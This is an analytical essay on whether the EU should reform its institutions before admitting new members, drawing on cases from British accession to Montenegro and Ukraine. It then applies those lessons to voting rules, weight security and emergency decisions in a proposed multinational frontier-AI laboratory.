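The best argument for reforming first is that every new member gains a veto over later reforms, which increases the number of governments that must agree. If a reform is already in place, a candidate has to accept it to join, even if it might have vetoed the same reform as a member.

France acted on this reasoning in 1969. After Charles de Gaulle resigned, his successors dropped the French veto on British membership, but they wanted the Six to settle the financing of the common agricultural policy first. Lashyn writes that France feared it could not get a favourable deal once the newcomers had joined. The Six agreed on the financing in 1970. The United Kingdom joined in 1973, spent years disputing its contribution, and won a rebate in 1984, but it never got the system replaced. French fears were justified, and settling the rules early worked because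 the British needed every member's consent to change them. The settlement also protected money for French farmers, and Lashyn notes that the three new members could have joined without it.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely the present members are to agree on a reform and how many countries would join in the meantime. Suppose each new member has a 10% chance of refusing the reform, independently of the others.

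| Chance that the present members agree | With one newcomer | With nine newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 23% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2% |

Finishing a reform first makes sense when it is within reach and nine countries are about to join. But if the reform has a 5% chance of being adopted, admitting one country lowers that chance by half a percentage point, while waiting for the reform would almost certainly keep that country out.

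New members also sometimes agree to give up vetoes. The ten states that joined in 2004 did so on asylum and border control that December. Lashyn observes that where the treaties require unanimity, a single member can block a decision whether the Union has 6, 27 or 37 members. Enlargement raises the risk of a blocked decision, but the risk would remain if no new states joined.

### Candidates as hostages

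The strongest objection to reforming first is that it lets any opponent of reform block candidates that have met every condition. A government that wants to keep its veto on taxation could delay Moldova's admission by refusing the tax reform, without raising any objection to Moldova itself.

In June 2001, Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice by 54% to 46%. EU governments had declared that the treaty would complete the institutional preparations for enlargement, so about 530,000 "no" votes put the timetable of a dozen candidates in doubt. Many of those voters were worried about Irish neutrality and Ireland's influence in the EU, which the candidates could do nothing about. Ireland approved the treaty in a second referendum in October 2002, in time for ten of the candidates to join in 2004.

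Linking admission to EU reform also weakens a candidate's reason to reform itself. Suppose its government values membership at 5 and puts the political damage from the necessary reforms, in lost votes and angry allies, at 2. The reforms are worthwhile only if the chance of joining is above 40%. A government that puts its chance at 80% will go ahead. If it also has to wait for an EU reform that it thinks has a 40% chance of passing, its chance of joining falls to 32% (0.8 × 0.4), and the sensible choice is to stop. The candidate would then be unready to join, so the EU's own readiness would go untested.

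North Macedonia's experience fits this fairly well. It changed its name in 2019 to end its dispute with Greece, but France blocked its accession talks that October, and Bulgaria later did the same. It has still not amended its constitution, partly because of domestic politics, but its politicians can also reasonably doubt that another concession would be the last.

In its 2025 enlargement paper, the European Commission wrote that accession rests on the "own-merits principle", under which each candidate advances according to its own progress, and that the EU "needs to be ready as well". These principles are in some tension because a candidate can make progress itself but cannot ensure that the EU is ready.

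Those who want reform before admission can reply that separating the two puts too little pressure on opponents of reform. A government that badly wants Ukraine in the EU has a reason to give up a veto only if Ukraine cannot join otherwise.

### A bargain among three

A small example shows when such a trade works. One member, the "reformer", wants reform but not enlargement, and another, the "enlarger", wants the reverse. Each can veto both reform and enlargement. The candidate wants to join and, as a member, would slightly prefer to keep its veto. The numbers are each party's gain or loss compared with no change.

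| Decision | Reformer | Enlarger | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform only | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| Admission only | −2 | +3 | +5 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | +4 |

If one member state wants enlargement and another wants reform, each vetoes the other's goal when it is proposed alone. Both gain from a package that combines the two, so it should succeed.

The deal fails if its two halves take effect at different times and promises are not binding. Once the reformer has its reform, admission would only leave it worse off, by 2, so it has a reason to block the candidate. The enlarger expects this and refuses to agree to the reform first. Admitting the candidate first has the same problem in reverse, and it is worse because the candidate, now a member, can also veto the reform. On these numbers neither order works, so the two halves have to take effect together, for instance in one accession treaty.

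Even then, the members can disagree about how much reform to include. If the gains and losses from reform grow in proportion to its size, the reformer would accept as little as two-thirds of the reform in the table, and the enlarger would accept up to one and a half times the amount in the table. Any amount between those limits leaves both better off, but each prefers a different amount, so each may hold out in the hope that the other is more impatient.

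The candidate bears the burden of waiting. If it loses 1 for each year it keeps up its own reforms, and would gain 4 from the package, it will give up once it expects to wait more than four years. The two members then have nothing left to trade, and they lose a deal that both would have accepted.

Some packages cannot succeed. If the reformer lost 5 from admission instead of 2, it would need a reform at least 1.67 times as large as the one in the table, which is more than the enlarger would accept. A deal would then require money or another concession.

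If the candidate joins automatically on a fixed date, a member that wants enlargement can simply wait and concede nothing, so a member that wants reform should never agree to such a date. A date on which the whole offer expires works better, because each member must then choose between a gain of +1 and nothing. But it is hard to make anyone believe in that deadline, since leaders can always set another.

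Election dates are harder to move. In June 2001 EU leaders set a goal for the first candidates to take part in the 2004 European elections, which gave Ireland and the other member states a reason to ratify the Treaty of Nice in time. Duff's target of July 2029 relies on the next European elections in the same way.

A deal is easier to reach when the first entrant is small, but it brings much less reform. If admission leaves the reformer worse off by 0.2 and the enlarger better off by 0.3, a tenth of the earlier figures, the reformer would settle for about 7% of the original reform and the enlarger would accept at most 15%. The country would then get in with a minor concession. Governments have been negotiating something similar for Montenegro, with a clause to suspend its vote and no change to their own vetoes.

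Selle (2026) suggests in *The Art of the Package Deal* that, since every accession treaty in effect changes the EU treaties, Montenegro's could also change how the EU calculates a qualified majority or phase out unanimity in some fields. The idea is good in principle, but admitting Montenegro is probably not important enough to persuade a government to give up a veto it values.

If the EU admits several small countries one by one on these terms, each gains a veto, and fewer admissions are left to trade for the larger reform. But a smooth first entry might convince the reformer that enlargement is less of a burden than it had feared.

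### Is the condition a pretext?

The example leaves out a government that wants neither reform nor enlargement. Such a government can say in public that the EU must reform first, then veto the reform, keeping the candidates out without openly opposing them. Critics who call absorption capacity an excuse suspect this tactic. Lashyn similarly describes the condition as an "emergency brake", and Duff describes even the criteria for candidates as a means to "repel unwelcome boarders".

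Lashyn also shows that many of the reforms people now justify by enlargement predate the current candidacies or have little to do with them. In 1980 three "wise men", whom the leaders had asked to review the institutions, warned that the Community "must put its own house in order" and admitted that its institutions were already cumbersome with nine members. By Lashyn's count, only one of the five institutional areas in the Group of Twelve's report is about enlargement. Lashyn concludes that enlargement is a "catalyst", a good opportunity to make changes the EU would need anyway. That seems right, but the worry about capacity may still be sincere, because a weakness that exists with 27 members can get worse with 36.

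To tell a real capacity limit from an excuse, one can look at what a government does:

| What to look at | Suggests a real limit | Suggests an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The demand | Names a particular reform in advance | Stays vague, or changes once others have met it |
| The candidate's size | Asks for more before Ukraine than before Montenegro | Asks the same of both |
| Its own conduct | Supports the reform, even at some cost to itself | Blocks the reform or shows no interest in it |
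| A narrower solution | Accepts a transition period that solves the problem | Finds another objection |

France's position in 2008 does well on this test. Sarkozy named one treaty, which France had helped to negotiate and had ratified, and France let Croatia join once it was in force. The French veto of 2019 is more doubtful. Opening talks with Albania and North Macedonia would not have put either of them in the Council for years, and their combined population is about 1% of the EU's, so the EU's capacity was hardly at stake. But France was using its leverage for a real demand, though not one about absorption. It had asked for a stricter accession procedure, and it dropped the veto when the other members agreed to one in March 2020.

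Governments have said since 2023 that the EU must get ready for enlargement, but as a group they have not named any reform that would make it ready. Leaders would probably act with more urgency if they believed that the EU might stop working with more members. Selle's explanation is that most member states acknowledge the dysfunction but are "quite happy" to keep a veto as a last resort.

That is a reason to doubt how seriously leaders take the condition, but it isn't evidence that they have used it to keep anyone out. Ukraine and Moldova opened clusters even though the Commission's reviews were late, and the governments that have held up candidates recently, such as Hungary's and Bulgaria's, mostly gave reasons other than the EU's capacity. Spain may also hold up a candidate. The New Union Post reported in September that Spain's campaign for EU recognition of its regional languages was a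 potential obstacle to Montenegro's accession.

The charge will be easier to judge when the first accession treaty reaches national parliaments. If a parliament rejects Montenegro because the EU has not reformed, it will have to explain which reform the EU needs before admitting a country of 600,000 people.

### Montenegro and Ukraine

The case for reforming first is weak for Montenegro, which is so small that it would add very little to the EU's population or spending. Blockmans, who wants reform and enlargement to go together, accepts that admitting Montenegro, Albania and Moldova may not require changing the EU's institutional design.

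Governments have in practice treated Montenegro this way. It had closed 21 chapters by 12 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Montenegro* (2026). Three days later the leaders discussed reform but adopted none, and by 19 November Montenegro had closed four more chapters.

The remaining concern is that Montenegro would gain a veto, which matters even for a very small state. But no major reform looks likely before 2028, when Montenegro hopes to join, so keeping it out would protect very little. It would also show the other candidates that a country can negotiate for 14 years, finish, and still not get in. The more immediate dangers are political, including several elections due in 2027, one of them in France.

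Ukraine is a different case because of its size and farmland. Blockmans expects its full membership to require "a politically difficult renegotiation" of the balance within the main institutions. Some of these changes can go into the accession treaty, but existing members' vetoes are harder to deal with there.

Requiring a new treaty before admission, the strictest version of reform first, would take too long. If a Convention opened in early 2027 and the process took almost eight years, as it did last time, the treaty would take effect around the end of 2034, several years after Ukraine could otherwise join. Reforms under the present treaties could come much sooner, and governments could agree on them while Ukraine is still negotiating.

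Ukraine is also the candidate most likely to make a package deal possible, because other governments want it in the EU badly enough to make concessions. Poland, the Baltic states and the Nordic members are among its strongest supporters, and most of them signed the 2022 statement against hasty treaty change. France and Germany want more majority voting and have been warier of rapid enlargement. Like the two members in the example, each group can offer something the other wants.

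Selle thinks supporters of majority voting have argued their case badly by talking mainly about overcoming blockages. Selle says they should tell small states that a Union unable to act leaves more power to large states, which can form their own groups outside it. For countries near Russia, this is a serious argument because they depend on joint decisions such as sanctions.

In a February policy paper for the Robert Schuman Foundation, Veronica Anghel outlines a bargain that would also involve the candidate countries. Their leaders should "trade speed for safeguards", while EU leaders should finance the transition and limit the use of vetoes. But every member state would have to accept the deal, including any whose government opposes both Ukraine's admission and majority voting. The others would have to offer such a government something else and, judging by Hungary's record, it would probably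 ask for money.

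## What this implies for a joint AI project that admits members

Much of the EU's difficulty comes from changing old rules while candidates wait. Governments that build advanced AI together could instead write their rules with later members in mind. In early December 2026 seven European countries launched a joint AI project, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which is a non-profit research laboratory. It combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will work on frontier models (those at or near the state of the art) and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

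The main proposals for joint AI projects usually take as their models CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory) and Intelsat (which ran the first global satellite network). One proposal borrows voting rules from EU bodies such as the European Investment Bank, but none appears to draw on the EU's experience of admitting states. Any lesson from enlargement is therefore an inference from the EU's record that no AI project has tested.

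### Who would join and who would vote

Four proposals show the range:

- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would give a single international facility a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI.
- Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, describe a European-led public laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.
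- Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, address "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to compete with the United States and China alone.
- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought, a research group, calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

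| Proposal | Founders | Voting | How others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A coalition, perhaps led by the United States and China | Not specified | Every country may take part, but few in the most advanced research |
| CERN for AI | EU and other EEA states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada | Partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | A supermajority of full members and of founders sets expansion policy |
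| Bridge powers | Mid-sized AI countries | Not specified | At several levels, down to "research partner" |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies | Weighted by share of ownership, with two-thirds for major decisions | By buying a share and accepting the rules |

MAGIC's founders would promise early on that all countries could take part. EU leaders made a similar promise at Copenhagen in 1993, before they had worked out what the Union would need to change.

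Petropoulos and colleagues come closest to the idea of absorption capacity, warning that the laboratory must avoid "institutional paralysis as its membership grows". They suggest a plan that lists in advance the events that would trigger a change in governance. Their triggers are advances in AI, but founders could easily add one for the number of members. Their proposal would also let the laboratory suspend a member's vote or expel the member, for instance for "deliberate obstruction". That ground is about as vague as a breach of "sincere cooperation" in the EU's proposed safeguard clause.

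Forethought's draft reverses the EU's default on admission. A single EU government can block a candidate, but under the draft an applicant that pays and accepts the rules gets in unless a two-thirds majority votes to exclude it. The same majority could also amend the treaty.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves would share 10%, and later entrants could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote, however many countries joined.

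It is less clear whether the United States could make major decisions alone. If the 23% of shares not yet sold carry no votes, it would start with 67.5% of the votes (52 ÷ 77), just enough for a two-thirds majority. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this requirement, which the allies would need most in the first years.

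### How Intelsat planned for growth

Intelsat's founders wrote rules for a larger membership before they had one. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they worked like this:

1. Votes followed expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%.
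2. Later entrants could hold at most 17% of the votes between them. Each founder's share shrank in proportion as they joined, but the United States was sure of at least 50.5%.
3. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the United States plus another 12.5% of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree.
4. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that much between them, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not stop it.

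In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. They launched their first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

The founders had also committed to renegotiating. Talks began in 1969, and new agreements took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had expected to lose influence in the renegotiation and accepted this in exchange for a quick deal on good terms. The founding rules lasted eight and a half years, and no single member could block their replacement.

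### Five founders and seven entrants

Suppose five founders decide by unanimity and admit seven more states. If each member has a 5% chance of blocking a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that it passes falls from 77% (0.95^5) to 54% (0.95^12). As in the EU, a single habitual blocker could do more damage than the increase in membership.

The founders could respond in three ways: fix a voting rule at the start that works at any size, reform the rules at each admission, or limit the entrants' votes. For the first and third, the chances of passing a proposal are:

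| Rule | 5 members | 12 members |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, never changed | 77% | 54% |
| All but one must agree, fixed at the founding | 98% | 88% |
| Two-thirds must agree, fixed at the founding | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Founders keep their vetoes, entrants get none | 77% | 77% |

A two-thirds rule needs no reform when members join. The EU's qualified majority works in much the same way, which is one reason ordinary lawmaking kept working after the 2004 enlargement. But the founders must choose the rule before they know who will join or what their AI will be able to do. They may also abandon it later, as EU governments did when they wrote a smaller Commission into the Lisbon Treaty and then cancelled it before it applied. Intelsat's scheduled renegotiation is a good answer to the first problem, since it lets members correct a rule that has turned out badly.

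Reforming at each admission is closer to the EU's method. If the seven join one at a time and every current member must first agree to a reform, the first reform needs five consents, the second needs six, and the seventh needs 11. That makes 56 consents, and if each has a 5% risk of being refused, the chance of getting them all is about 6% (0.95^56). If all seven join together after a single reform, only five consents are needed, and the chance of getting them is 77%.

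The 6% figure is too pessimistic, because governments bargain until a text is acceptable. The method also lets members learn from each entry and bargain over candidates that other members badly want. It could suit a project that expects one or two admissions, but with seven admissions, the later reforms would need the agreement of states that had just gained a veto.

Limiting the entrants' votes stops the decline but can't raise the figure above 77%, because the founders keep their vetoes. A temporary limit, like the one EU governments have discussed for Montenegro, would only postpone the fall to 54%. The proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues is easier to defend. Partial members would have no vote, but they would pay much less and work only on less sensitive research. A country with chips or large data centres might still refuse these terms and build a rival project. *International Institutions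 for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that clubs of like-minded states that set rules for AI find decisions easier but may struggle to enlist other countries later.

Based on the EU's record, a majority rule fixed at the founding, with a set date for review, looks like the best of the three options, because the reform would be done before any candidate had to wait for it. But an AI project would differ from the EU in ways that could change this conclusion.

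### Secrets that nobody can take back

The EU can freeze a member's funds, and it may soon be able to suspend a newcomer's vote more easily. A joint AI project has no equivalent remedy for a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because expelling a government that has copied them doesn't remove its copies.

This strengthens the case for reform before admitting members, but mainly for security reform, because a better voting rule would not change the chance of a leak. If each government with a full copy has a 2% chance a year of letting it leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% a year with five copies and 22% with twelve.

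Instead of handing out copies of the weights, Forethought suggests, the founders could encrypt them and give each founder one part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. Later entrants would have no copy to leak, so admitting them would be much less dangerous. Forethought is unsure that this is technically feasible, however, and the scheme would not protect what researchers know. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, not patents, so that knowledge matters.

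Groups that share no models can admit members more freely, so their growth is weak evidence of how quickly a joint laboratory could expand. Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, was due to reach 24 members in June 2026, when the EU and several other participants joined (Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026)). The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, had 29 founding signatories in July (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)).

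### Decisions in days

In the EU, turning Hungary's refusals over Ukraine into delays of weeks or months counted as progress. An AI project that discovers a theft, or a model behaving dangerously, may have only days to respond, so even Intelsat's 60-day fallback would be far too slow.

The need to act quickly strengthens the case for ending unanimity before anyone joins, at least for decisions that governments make themselves. Governments need not make many. Petropoulos and colleagues would leave daily decisions to an executive director and involve governments only in major strategic ones. Abecassis and colleagues also want leaders to have enough autonomy for "accountability without paralysis". If a director can act alone in an emergency, having twelve members rather than five makes little difference to the response.

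The effect of adding members also depends on what happens when governments fail to agree. Each new member can block a model's release if release requires unanimity, but can also keep a training run going if stopping it requires unanimity. With the same 5% risk per member, an attempt to stop a run would fail 23% of the time with five members and 46% with twelve.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) separates the two kinds of decision to some extent, though it aims to hold back development, not share it. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, needs consensus for "proactive" decisions and can veto its technical body's recommendations. A joint laboratory could go further and let a few members order a pause, but require a majority to resume. Founders who care about safety should probably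 settle this before the general voting rule.

### One state with most of the computers

Formal votes matter less when one member owns most of the hardware. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% in 2025, against 15% for China and 5% for the EU. No EU member is as dominant. Germany, the largest, has 19% of the EU's population and could not take the single market with it if it left.

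If the dominant state is a founder, there is less reason to reform the voting rules before others join, because seven small entrants would barely change who decides. The other founders have more reason to worry about the dominant state than about the new members. Forethought would place half the project's computing capacity outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to "kill switches" for the data centres. These measures are meant to deter the United States from seizing the project once the project has built AGI. They would also give allies some power that does not depend on votes.

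The case for reforming before admitting members is much stronger if the dominant state joins last. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, while the other six G7 countries together had about 79,000. If bridge powers founded a project and the United States then applied, it would bring nearly 14 times as much computing capacity as those six. The founders would want to cap its vote before it joined, because afterwards it could threaten to withdraw its machines whenever it lost a vote. But the United States would be very unlikely to accept Intelsat's 17% limit on entrants, so the founders might have to choose between keeping control and gaining its computing capacity.

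### Founders few enough to rewrite the rules

Amending the EU treaties requires all 27 governments to agree and all 27 countries to ratify the change. Five founders of an AI project could negotiate a change much faster, especially if their treaty allowed two-thirds of them to adopt it. That weakens the case for reform before the first admission, because a mistake would be fairly easy to correct. But if changes still require unanimity, the relative ease of agreement among fewer members is a reason to reform before the seventh admission.

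Some projects would start large. The proposed CERN for AI would have 33 founders, six more than the EU has members, if every state in the European Economic Area joined, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

The project's legal form might help. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership under EU law, partly because it is quick to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, began work ten months after it was proposed. The Council can create such a body and change its rules by qualified majority, so no single EU government could block a reform. But the six founders from outside the EU would have no vote in the Council, and they might reasonably ask for a say over changes before contributing money.

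EFAI is closer to the small case. If its seven founders decide by unanimity, all seven must agree to switch to majority rule today, and each country they admit before the switch would be one more that has to agree.
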